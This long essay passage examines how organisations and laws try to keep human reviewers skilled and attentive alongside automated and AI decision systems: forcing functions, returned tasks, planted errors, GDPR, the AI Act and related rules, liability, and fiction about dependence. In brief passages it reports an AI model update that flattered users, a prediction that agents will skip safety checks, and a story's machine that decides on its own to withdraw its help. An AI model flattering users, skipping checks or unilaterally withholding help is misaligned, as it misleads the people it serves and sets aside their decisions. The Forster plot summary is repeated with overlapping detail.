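A student who has chosen a learning mode can usually leave it when she gets stuck, which is when she is most tempted to. Maier and colleagues cite research showing that people may bypass guardrails when an unrestricted assistant is available. They also cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them rely on the system more. The students who stay in a learning mode may therefore mostly be those who would have worked hard anyway. To test this, developers could check their records and publish how often students switch to the ordinary assistant before finishing a problem.

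A firm that earns more when people use its product more has a further reason to remove such limits. In the fractions experiment, people who got feedback asked for help on 13% fewer problems than people with the plain assistant, and people who got the reward asked for help on 23% fewer. A company that charged for each problem it helped with would have lost the same share of its revenue. Charging for each message could have the opposite effect, since a series of hints takes more messages than one answer. But customers annoyed by the hints can move to a competitor. OpenAI expects developers who use its models to face this pressure, and writes in the Model Spec that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". Anthropic describes Claude as central to its commercial success.

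Companies can also remove helpful friction without meaning to. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, although the Model Spec already discouraged such sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that OpenAI traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later withdrew the update. Such a signal could also work against forcing functions. In the experiment with meals, people who liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so training on their ratings could favour the designs that misled them.

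Organisations that buy AI systems have a stronger reason to keep the limits, because they have to deal with the mistakes. A school wants its students to pass exams without a chatbot, and a benefits office has to correct wrongful refusals. Either can impose a limit that its students or staff would not choose for themselves. Stackpole reports that Accenture requires its staff to answer four questions about risk before they start an AI project, and that higher-risk projects automatically get additional checks. A private user has nobody to impose such a rule, and can only choose a learning mode and try to stay in it.

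## Returning tasks to people and testing them with planted errors

Delays and hints leave the software involved in every case. An employer can go further and return some tasks to staff to do without it, as airlines do to keep pilots in practice. An employer can also leave the software running and plant errors in the work to see whether staff notice, as airports do when they add images of guns and bombs to X-rays of passengers' bags.

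### Choosing the cases and measuring the effect

A manager who wants to return some benefit claims from the software to her officers has to decide which ones, how many and when. If she picks them at random, officers practise on the mixture they would face in an outage. If she picks easy claims, they will make fewer mistakes but learn little about hard ones. She might give each officer two claims a day, switch the software off for one day a month, or return claims only to officers whose results are getting worse. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* recommends scaling automation down during quiet periods, because people's attention slips when they have too little to do.

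What she should measure depends on why she is doing this. If she wants attentive officers, she needs to know how many of the software's errors they catch afterwards. If she wants skilled officers, she needs to know how well they decide without it. For the second purpose, Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose regular "AI-off" tests and a simple measure of drift:

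drift = [Q_H(t₂) − Q_H(t₁)] / (t₂ − t₁)

Q_H(t) is a person's unaided performance at time t. An officer who gets 85% of claims right in January and 82% in July has a drift of −0.5 percentage points a month. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a simulation. If each real test had 50 claims, chance alone could move an officer's result by about 14 points, so a three-point fall would be weak evidence of a real decline. Pooling the results of 20 officers would reduce this margin to about three points.

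### Ten minutes of manual control

The researchers who studied complacency in flight simulators also ran the best-known experiment on returned tasks. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy ran a similar simulation for three 30-minute sessions, with an automated system monitoring the engines.

One group took over the engine task from the system for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did so. The remaining participants never did. Everyone was poor at detecting the system's failures during the first 40 minutes. When the system resumed the engine task, both groups that had used manual control detected significantly more failures than before.

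Ten minutes out of 90 is not much time, and returning the task only to weak monitors took even less. But the experiment followed people for only 40 minutes after the task went back to the system, so it does not show how often an employer would have to repeat the exercise. It also tested attention, and people do not forget how to read an engine gauge in 40 minutes, so little can be concluded about officers who have not decided a claim for two years. The researchers could identify the weak monitors because they controlled the failures. An office would need planted errors, or some other check, to identify them.

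### Manual flying and navigation by the stars

Aviation has had to deal with the longer-term problem. Sellen and Horvitz describe China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 whose crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure in 1985. The pilot became disoriented, and the aircraft plunged 30,000 feet.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand, in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. Its European counterpart issued similar advice that year. The FAA cited an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents that found an increase in manual handling errors. Such data cannot show that a lack of practice caused the errors. The advice was not binding, and in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to tell how often airline pilots actually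 flew by hand.

In an experiment published in 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument.

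A pilot who switches off the autopilot but keeps the map display on may be practising the skill that least needs practice. Similarly, a benefits officer who gets a returned claim with the relevant documents already picked out would practise adding up incomes, but not deciding which documents matter.

The US Naval Academy began teaching celestial navigation again in 2015 for a different reason, largely concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position from the sun and stars. The academy had dropped its requirement to learn it in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was far more accurate and much easier to use. The new teaching reportedly took only a few hours, which is enough to explain the method but probably not to make anyone quick or reliable at it. Even so, it is worth something to have some officers who know the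 method exists and could relearn it.

### Proposals for AI systems

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, describes how AI agents could divide up work and pass it to other agents or to people. It proposes that such a system should "perhaps" sometimes give people tasks it would otherwise have kept, purely to maintain their skills. The system could also ask experts to explain their judgements or to say in advance what might go wrong.

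Tomašev and colleagues want the system to track what each junior employee can do and assign her tasks just beyond that. They prefer this to having recruits watch an agent work. A recruit at the benefits office might first complete claims from a template that an agent had partly filled in, then from an empty template, and then with no help.

The proposal is untested. Tomašev and colleagues give it about a page of a long paper and do not specify how many tasks people would need or how the system would judge which tasks are just beyond their ability. The driving experiment by Srivastava and colleagues tested a related idea, but in a one-hour simulator session rather than over a career. Tomašev and colleagues also cite research linking algorithmic management, in which software assigns and monitors people's work, to stress and worse jobs. A system that records every recruit's weaknesses could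 easily have the same effects.

Competition is another difficulty. The paper predicts that agents in a market will skip expensive safety checks to undercut one another, and calls for rules to prevent this. The same pressure would discourage agents from giving work to slower humans to maintain their skills.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, start earlier, with the decision whether to automate a role at all. They work at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, although their protocol is not the bank's official policy. A role goes through these checks in order, and the first one it fails decides the outcome:

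| Check | Requirement to pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of automating | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
| Loss of tacit knowledge | Score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Loss of resilience | Score below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| Exposure to regulation | Score below 0.70 | AI does the work, a person supervises |
| Loss of trust and morale | Score below 0.70 | AI assists, a person decides |
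| Weighted average of the four risks | Score below 0.60 | AI does the work, a person supervises |

In their illustrations, invoice entry passes every check and the firm automates it. Senior reviews of software architecture stay with people because they depend on tacit knowledge (0.80). The first response to technical incidents also stays with people, because automating it would reduce resilience (0.82).

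The score for tacit knowledge shows how much depends on the weights:

0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

Here κ is how fully the firm can write the work down, IR is how hard the expertise would be to rebuild, and CM is how much damage errors would do. All three run from 0 to 1. If κ is 1, the score cannot exceed 0.6, so a role with fully written rules always passes this check, however long it would take to train new staff. This is a serious gap, because accounting for fixed assets largely follows written rules, and the accounting firm described earlier still lost the ability to do it. The resilience check does include whether a manual fallback exists, but having no fallback and no tolerance for downtime adds at most 0.35, half the score at which a role fails.

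A separate warning looks at whole processes. It appears when automated steps take up at least 80% of the working time, unless the law requires human involvement in one of the remaining steps. This exception seems too generous, because a person whom the law requires to be there may no longer know how to do the work. (The next section discusses such laws.)

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge limits in their protocol. Staff at the laboratory agreed on the weights and thresholds among themselves, and a study of past automation decisions has no results yet. Two analysts could rate the same role differently, and a firm determined to cut costs could adjust the weights until it got the answer it wanted. They propose that a named person approve every change and that the firm keep a record of it.

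### When practice is worth its errors

Suppose the benefits office returns 50 of its 1,000 monthly claims to officers, who make mistakes 5 percentage points more often than the software. This adds 2.5 errors a month. Now suppose the software fails for a month and officers must decide all 1,000 claims. They would get 30% wrong without practice and 10% with it, so practice prevents 200 errors, as many as it adds in 80 months. Practice therefore reduces total errors if such outages happen more often than once every 80 months, or a little under seven years.

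These figures are invented, and the answer changes quickly with them:

| Assumption | Extra errors a month | Errors prevented per outage | Break-even interval between outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2.5 | 200 | 80 months |
| Officers err 10 points more often than the software | 5 | 200 | 40 months |
| Outage affects only 250 claims | 2.5 | 50 | 20 months |
| Practice cuts errors only from 30% to 25% | 2.5 | 50 | 20 months |
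| Office must return 200 claims for the same benefit | 10 | 200 | 20 months |

Nobody knows how much practice people need to keep their skills. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, people who did a fifth of their tasks without AI still lost most of their skill when the AI was very capable.

The example also leaves out staff time. If each claim takes half an hour, the 50 returned claims take 25 hours a month, and an outage would take 500 hours. The office would need at least three or four officers to finish those 500 hours of work in a month, so keeping one expert practiced would not be enough.

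The office could avoid most of the practice errors, though. The software still works on ordinary days, so the office can compare the software's answer with the officer's before sending the letter, and ask a colleague to settle any disagreement. Officers would also learn from the comparison. They could also practise on closed claims whose correct outcome is known, as pilots practise in simulators. An officer who knows that no claimant is waiting may take less care, and she cannot telephone anyone to ask about a missing payslip. But no claimant suffers from her mistakes, whereas errors on live claims affect people who never agreed to help train her (a later section discusses whether that is fair).

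Closed claims therefore seem like the better place to start for most offices. Live claims make more sense for skills that staff can't practice on a file, such as interviewing a claimant.

### Planted images in airport screening

The most extensive use of planted errors is threat image projection, which many airports run during bag screening. Real bombs and guns are extremely rare in passengers' luggage, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. The X-ray system therefore adds a stored image of a weapon to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects something, she presses a button and learns at once whether the image was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without it; otherwise, the bag goes for a further search.

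In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item in a covert test than an average screener.

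This is good evidence that planted images measure something real, but the evidence that they make screeners better is weaker. Detection of planted images rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had just become familiar with the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images each and had to replace only a tenth of them every year. The study also had no comparison group of screeners who never saw planted images.

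Some planted images look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a study in which 83 professional screeners viewed 600 planted images. In about one image in six, the weapon lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. These images had a small effect on the overall result. Without them, screeners at the airport would have missed an estimated 12.8% of planted weapons instead of 11.7%. Leaving out simple bags had a much larger effect, lowering the detection rate by about ten percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a screener's score on planted images probably overstates how many real weapons the screener would find.

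Scoring individuals also takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues estimate that about 100 per person are enough for a rough comparison between screeners, if the images are sufficiently hard. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend a stricter standard, which took 159 to 324 images depending on the half-year.

Another weakness of the scores is that they count only the weapons a screener finds, so someone who flagged every bag would score 100%. An airport can measure false alarms by showing stored images of whole bags, some with a weapon and some without, but only where screeners cannot see the real bag beside them. Also, if nearly every weapon a screener has ever seen was planted, she may relax when the system shows that the one she has just found was not, even though that is when she should worry.

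### Planting errors in benefit and credit files

Unlike lowering a system's accuracy, planting errors gives staff more errors to find without giving the public worse decisions. In the toy example from the section on lowering accuracy, a system that is right 98% of the time leaves about 18 errors per 1,000 claims after the officer's review. Reducing its accuracy to 95% would make her more attentive but leave 40. If her manager instead planted errors until she saw as many as she would with the 95% system, she would catch a fifth of the real ones and leave 16. This assumes that she cannot tell planted errors from real ones and that catching them makes her just as attentive.

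An airport can add a gun to an image and remove it a second later. A fake benefit claim is harder to plant, because the payslips, address and history must agree, and an officer who looks up the invented claimant in another database will find nothing. It may be easier to take a closed claim, change the names and replace the software's correct decision with a wrong one. The office would also have to make sure that a planted refusal never produced a letter or stopped a payment. Similarly, a lender would have to keep planted applications out of credit records.

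Planted errors only work in cases with a clear right answer. A screener who misses a gun in a bag has made a mistake, but nobody can say for certain whether a lender should have refused a borderline applicant. Errors planted in credit files would therefore have to be plain mistakes, such as an income with an extra zero or a debt that belongs to someone else. Good results would show that staff catch plain mistakes, but would not show how well they judge borderline cases.

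The test should include correct decisions too, or it would reward an officer who overturned everything.

Offices also handle far fewer cases than airports. The screeners saw an average of 345 planted images every six months. An officer who reviews 400 claims a month, 3% of them planted, would need more than eight months to see 100 planted claims, and reviewing those at 15 minutes each would take her 25 hours. An office could get useful results sooner by measuring a whole team, and should be very cautious about rewarding or disciplining individuals.

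Telling officers straight away which errors were planted, as airports do, would help prevent the loss of trust Bainbridge warned about. It would also give them feedback they rarely get on real claims.

But a manager can plant only the kinds of error she already recognises. Robodebt's managers might have planted arithmetical mistakes in the debt calculations, and careful officers would have found them. The managers would not have planted a debt based on averaged income, because they thought such debts were correct.

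## Laws that require a human decision

An organisation can drop a voluntary limit that becomes inconvenient, but a law can require it to keep people involved. Some laws prohibit a system from making certain decisions alone. Others require an organisation to appoint someone who can understand the system, overrule it and switch it off. A ban on fully automated decisions is easy to satisfy on paper, because an officer who confirms every refusal without reading the file has still taken part. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much involvement is enough.

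### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, explain their side and contest the decision. In those cases, a human might review the decision only after it is made and only if the person asks.

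In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered what counts as a decision. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

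The court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the scoring company could avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to its clients, and the applicant could not find out how the score worked, because the bank generally does not know. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if nobody complains. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and whether an exception applied.

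The ruling makes it legally important how closely people follow a system, which is a sensible response to over-reliance. But the court did not say what share of scores a bank must follow before the score counts as the decision, and a high share does not prove over-reliance. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, a perfect reviewer will accept 999 of its decisions, while someone who approves everything without opening a file will accept all 1,000.

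### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that assess benefit claims, creditworthiness or job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it, and stop it with a button or similar control. They must also be able to remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls "automation bias". Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

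These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

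Article 14 does not generally require a person to review each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. In Skitka's experiments, explaining automation bias to students solved only part of the problem and adding a second crew member did not help, which suggests some caution about both approaches. Two people checking separately might still do better than two people sharing a screen.

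### The UK's new rule

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox (2026) summarises the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

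Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*, an organisation can now let software alone make most decisions that significantly affect people. It must tell them about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data. For example, a benefits office could automate a simple housing claim, but a disability claim contains health data, so the office would need the claimant's explicit consent or a specific justification in law to automate that decision.

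Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The articles do not define "meaningful", but ministers can do so through regulations that Parliament must approve. The ICO opened a consultation on draft guidance in March 2026. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the draft requires a reviewer to consider the relevant data while the decision can still be changed. The reviewer must also have the power to change the decision and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. Before the reform, the ICO had similarly advised that reviewers should check a system's recommendations and not routinely apply them, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019).

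Under the UK approach, as Chambers explains to employers, an organisation can admit that nobody is meaningfully involved in a decision and apply the safeguards. This makes it easier to be honest, because a ban on fully automated decisions would give the organisation a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. The drawback is that claimants who do not contest a decision may never have a person look at their case.

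It is hard to tell how much checking already happens. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI reported checking its output, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported and don't show how often a check changes anything.

### California's law on dismissals

In September 2026, California's governor signed a law, effective 1 July 2027, on the use of automated systems to discipline or dismiss employees. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying "solely" on such a system for these decisions. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer cannot use the output if the reviewer fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must also tell the employee in writing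 that it relied primarily on a system and that a human reviewed the decision.

The law's weakness is that a reviewer can corroborate the system's output with the data that produced it, as well as with personnel files or witness interviews. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner fails to record half the boxes she packs, and the system recommends dismissing her for low productivity. A reviewer who looks only at the scanner data will find that it supports the recommendation. An officer who checked Robodebt's sums would have had the same problem. The Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) analyses a June 2026 draft that would have required an independent investigation, but the final law does not require one.

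The law also leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors. A broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered all three, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law does not define "primarily", and the National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts that employers and employees will fight over the word's meaning in court.

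### What the laws require of the reviewer

| Law | When a person must be involved | What it requires of that person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In making significant decisions, or afterwards on request under some exceptions | Nothing specific in the article |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While a high-risk system is in use | Competence, training and authority |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | On request, after a fully automated decision | Nothing specific in the articles |
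| California, SB 947 | When an employer relies primarily on a system to discipline or dismiss someone | Nothing about training, time or skill |

Guidance fills some of these gaps. For example, European data protection authorities have advised since 2018 that a reviewer under Article 22 needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

None of these provisions expressly requires the reviewer to keep practising the work without the system, or the organisation to test whether she still can. The AI Act comes closest, because a reviewer who has lost her skills arguably no longer has the "necessary competence" it requires. But an office could easily send her on one training course and treat her as competent for the next ten years, so that she satisfies the rule while gradually losing the skills it depends on.

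### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that officials be free to overrule the system, and others try to make human involvement meaningful. Green concludes that most such rules are mistaken because people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. In earlier experiments by Green and Yiling Chen, for instance, people who used a risk assessment tool could not reliably judge the accuracy of either the tool or their own predictions.

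Green thinks a rule people cannot carry out may be worse than an obvious gap in the law. An agency can defend a flawed system by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official, who did not choose the system and may have had little chance of spotting the error. The requirement then makes it easier for the government to adopt systems it should not use.

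This is a strong objection to treating human review as sufficient, but a weaker reason to abandon it, and Green does not propose letting the software decide alone. In Michigan, MiDAS fraud findings that involved staff held up better than fully automatic ones, which suggests that even very poor review can sometimes be better than none.

### How often reviewers overrule a system

Some reviewers hardly ever change a decision. In 2014, Poland introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Job centre staff could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases. The reasons given in accounts of the system include lack of time, fear of having to justify a change to a manager, and a belief that the software was objective. The software might also have been right nearly every time, but we cannot tell from the override rate alone.

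Other reviewers overrule a system often and make things worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that when American bail judges overruled an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better, apparently because they used relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

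The most encouraging evidence comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a tool that estimated the risk to a child. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, cite later work in which staff changed their decisions in response to the same tool but showed neither significant automation bias nor significant aversion to the tool. The hotline staff could consult other records about the family, whereas Polish job centre staff had little time to look into anything. So Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms seems too general, though it may well be true of many offices.

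### Making review work

One reply to Green is that governments should train reviewers and test them, for example with planted errors. The results from the bail judges support testing in particular. If only one reviewer in ten improves on the system, an office needs to find out which reviewers do before it lets all of them overrule the system.

Reviewers also need time and authority. Suppose ten officers each work 150 hours a month and together must review 20,000 decisions a month. They have four and a half minutes per decision, too little to read a file that takes 15. A law that requires review of every decision but doesn't require adequate staffing would in effect require them to skim. And an officer who has to justify every change to her manager, but never an acceptance, will probably accept too many of the system's decisions.

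Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine and approve the plan.

An office could collect such evidence by recording every decision that an officer overturns and having an experienced colleague judge the case without knowing which answer came from the software. In the hypothetical benefits office described earlier, the officer overturned 70 of 1,000 decisions and was right in about 40 of those cases. To have a good chance of distinguishing this from a coin toss, the office would need about 380 overturned decisions, or roughly 5,500 reviewed claims. A large agency could collect that many in a pilot, but a small one might have to pool results with others. The office would still need to plant errors or recheck a sample of accepted decisions to learn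 what its officers missed.

### Liability as a reason to check

A law can also let the organisation choose how to check decisions, and make someone pay for the harm when a decision is wrong. Obidzinski and Oytana use a mathematical model to study who should pay. In the model, a manufacturer chooses how accurate to make an AI system, and a user decides whether to buy it and how much effort to put into her own judgement. A wrong decision may harm a third party.

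In the model, the best rule is to make the user fully liable if the user knows how accurate the system is. Suppose the user is an office and each error causes £10,000 of damage. If the office must pay for all the damage, it would pay up to £100 more per decision for software that is wrong 4% of the time instead of 5%. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to make the improvement if it costs less than that. But if the office believes the software never makes mistakes, it will pay nothing extra for the better version. Making the manufacturer pay for half the damage would restore some of the incentive, because the improvement would save the manufacturer £50 per decision whatever the office believed.

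Sharing liability can also, under some conditions, lead an overconfident user to put in more effort, even though she pays a smaller share of the damage, because the manufacturer changes the system's accuracy in a way that can make her own judgement more worthwhile. But effort in this model means working out what is at stake, such as whether a patient with cancer would benefit from intensive treatment, not checking the system's diagnosis. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about review. The model also assumes that both sides can afford to pay.

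Penalties become less effective as systems improve, for the same reason that bonuses do. In the model by Huang and colleagues, with the values from their main illustration, a worker who can find at most two-thirds of the AI's errors does best to find about 58% of them if the AI is right 65% of the time. If it is right 95% of the time, she does best not to check at all. For her to find 58% again, her own loss from a failed task would have to rise from 6 units to 70, while her gain from a success is 8. Few people would accept a job on those terms, and Huang and colleagues find that stronger incentives do not always benefit the institution.

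Placing most of the liability on organisations is therefore more realistic, because they can spread the risk over many decisions and choose how much time their reviewers get. The penalties still have to be large enough to matter. California's law sets a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review takes a manager two hours at $60 an hour, and one skipped review in ten leads to a penalty, skipping a review saves the employer $120 and costs it an average of $50 in penalties. Lawsuits could cost far more, since the law also provides for punitive damages and legal fees. Once someone has shown that an employer used a system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This gives employers a good reason to keep records of their reviews, but not necessarily to employ reviewers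 who are good at finding mistakes.

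## Dependence and self-limiting machines in fiction

A law that requires human review is a limit people impose on a machine. Novelists have written about such limits since the nineteenth century. They have also imagined machines that limit themselves after concluding that too much help harms people. People can repeal the limits they impose, but they may not know that a machine has limited itself.

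An author decides how a story turns out, so a story is not evidence that dependence ends in collapse or that a ban would prevent it. But each story relies on assumptions about people and machines, some of which researchers could test.

### Societies that set no limit in time

E. M. Forster's *The eternal moment, and other stories* (1928) includes "The Machine Stops", which first appeared in 1909. People live alone in identical underground rooms, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation at the press of a button. It also assigns people their rooms, and a Central Committee decides who may become a parent. Vashti, a lecturer, is content with this life, but her son Kuno wants to see the surface. He builds his strength by walking along railway platforms and holding a pillow at arm's length. After he climbs out without a permit, the Committee threatens to expel him to the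 surface, where the air is supposed to kill him.

In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), nobody limits the Machine that supports an underground population, and the only restrictions fall on people who might manage without it. The authorities kill babies who look likely to grow strong, and later they abolish the respirators that people need outside. As people get better at their own duties, they know less about their neighbours', until nobody understands the whole Machine. When the music develops a fault, Vashti, the main character, complains, and the committee in charge of repairs promises to forward her complaint. After a while she stops noticing the fault, and others get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. The people of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works only after the repair machinery itself has broken down. Soon the Machine stops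 and the people underground die.

Forster assumes that people accept faults that develop gradually. Experiments on complacency give some reason to doubt this, since people who notice a failure tend to watch the system more closely for a while. But unlike Vashti, who could only complain, those people could do something about the failure. Researchers could test Forster's assumption by making a system worse in small steps and counting how many users report it. The plot also depends on a single system that does everything everywhere, and so can fail everywhere at once. A government could check how close it is to this by listing which of its services share a supplier.

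Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Player Piano* (1952) is about status more than survival. Automated factories in Ilium, New York, need only a few engineers and managers, and people qualify for those jobs by their test scores. Most other people have a house and enough to live on, but can choose only between the army and a public works corps. Engineers recorded the movements of a skilled machinist, Rudy Hertz, and the machines now repeat them, so he is no longer needed.

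The limit in this novel is a revolt. A mob destroys the factories and goes much further than its leaders intended, wrecking useful machines too. Almost at once, people start repairing the machines because they enjoy the work. So the people of Ilium still have their abilities but have lost the chance to be useful, and giving them back a task might not restore that chance if everyone knew that a machine could do the job better.

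Vonnegut assumes that people with an income but no necessary work lose their self-respect. Researchers could test this by comparing workers who lose their jobs to automation but keep their income with similar workers who keep their jobs. They would also need to find out whether people miss the work itself or the standing that came with it, because a hobby might replace the work but not the standing.

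### Bans imposed by people

In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller reaches a country that has outlawed most machinery, and officials confiscate his watch. The ban began with a treatise by a professor there, who argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had and that many people already spent their lives tending them. He admitted that people stripped of every tool would die within six weeks, so he wanted to destroy only the machines they could do without, before people came to depend on more of them.

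A civil war followed, which reportedly killed half the population. The winners banned everything invented in the previous 271 years, a period chosen after years of argument over whether to ban a mangle used by washerwomen, and just long enough to include it. Butler is joking, but a cutoff date has one advantage over the accuracy cap proposed by Acemoglu and colleagues, because officials have to find out only when a machine was invented, not how well it works. However, it bans harmless machines along with harmful ones.

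The professor assumes that giving up a machine gets harder the longer people use it. Researchers could check this by estimating every few years what it would cost an organisation to work without its software. The Post Office's trouble in replacing Horizon suggests he was sometimes right.

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) is set thousands of years after a revolt against thinking machines. A religious commandment says, "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." One character explains that people once handed their thinking to machines in the hope of becoming free, but this only let other people with machines enslave them. She also says the revolt took away a crutch and forced human minds to develop. Schools now train people called Mentats to calculate and analyse. Navigators guide spaceships using a drug called spice, which lets them foresee a safe course.

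The ban protects people from machines but does not make them independent. The empire cannot travel between planets without the navigators' guild, and the guild cannot work without spice, which comes from a single planet. The Mentats also make mistakes. Thufir Hawat, one of the best, suspects the wrong person of treason.

Herbert assumes that people can learn to replace machines if they have to. This is plainly false for arithmetic, since no amount of training would bring a person close to a computer's speed. It may be more realistic for tasks such as judging a witness or planning a negotiation, where researchers could compare trained people with software on the same cases. The skills in *Dune* also depend on schools that train people for years, which a real ban would not create by itself.

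Isaac Asimov's short story "The Feeling of Power" (1958) imagines a society in which everyone relies on computers and nobody remembers how to multiply. A junior technician, Myron Aub, works out how to do it on paper, and astonished officials check his answers on a pocket computer. Generals then realise that people who can calculate could steer missiles, and that people are more expendable than computers. Aub is horrified by this use of his discovery and kills himself.

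In Asimov's story, no limit on the computers preserves or restores the skill of multiplying by hand, and recovering it makes no one better off. Asimov assumes that someone can work out a lost method while the machines still run. This is believable for multiplication, which has few steps and answers that anyone with a computer can check. It is much less believable for a language model, because its calculations do not follow steps that a person could copy. A firm could test whether its staff can recover a method by giving them the software without its manual and seeing whether they can learn to do its work. This is best done while the software is still available to check their answers.

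### Machines that choose to leave

John W. Campbell's story *The Machine*, published in the magazine *Astounding* in February 1935 under the name Don A. Stuart, is about a machine that chooses to limit itself. According to a detailed plot summary by the blogger mporcius (2021), people on a distant planet built the Machine and told it to improve their lives. It did all their work and solved all their problems, and over many generations they became ignorant and worshipped it as a god. The Machine concluded that it was not improving their lives, and left.

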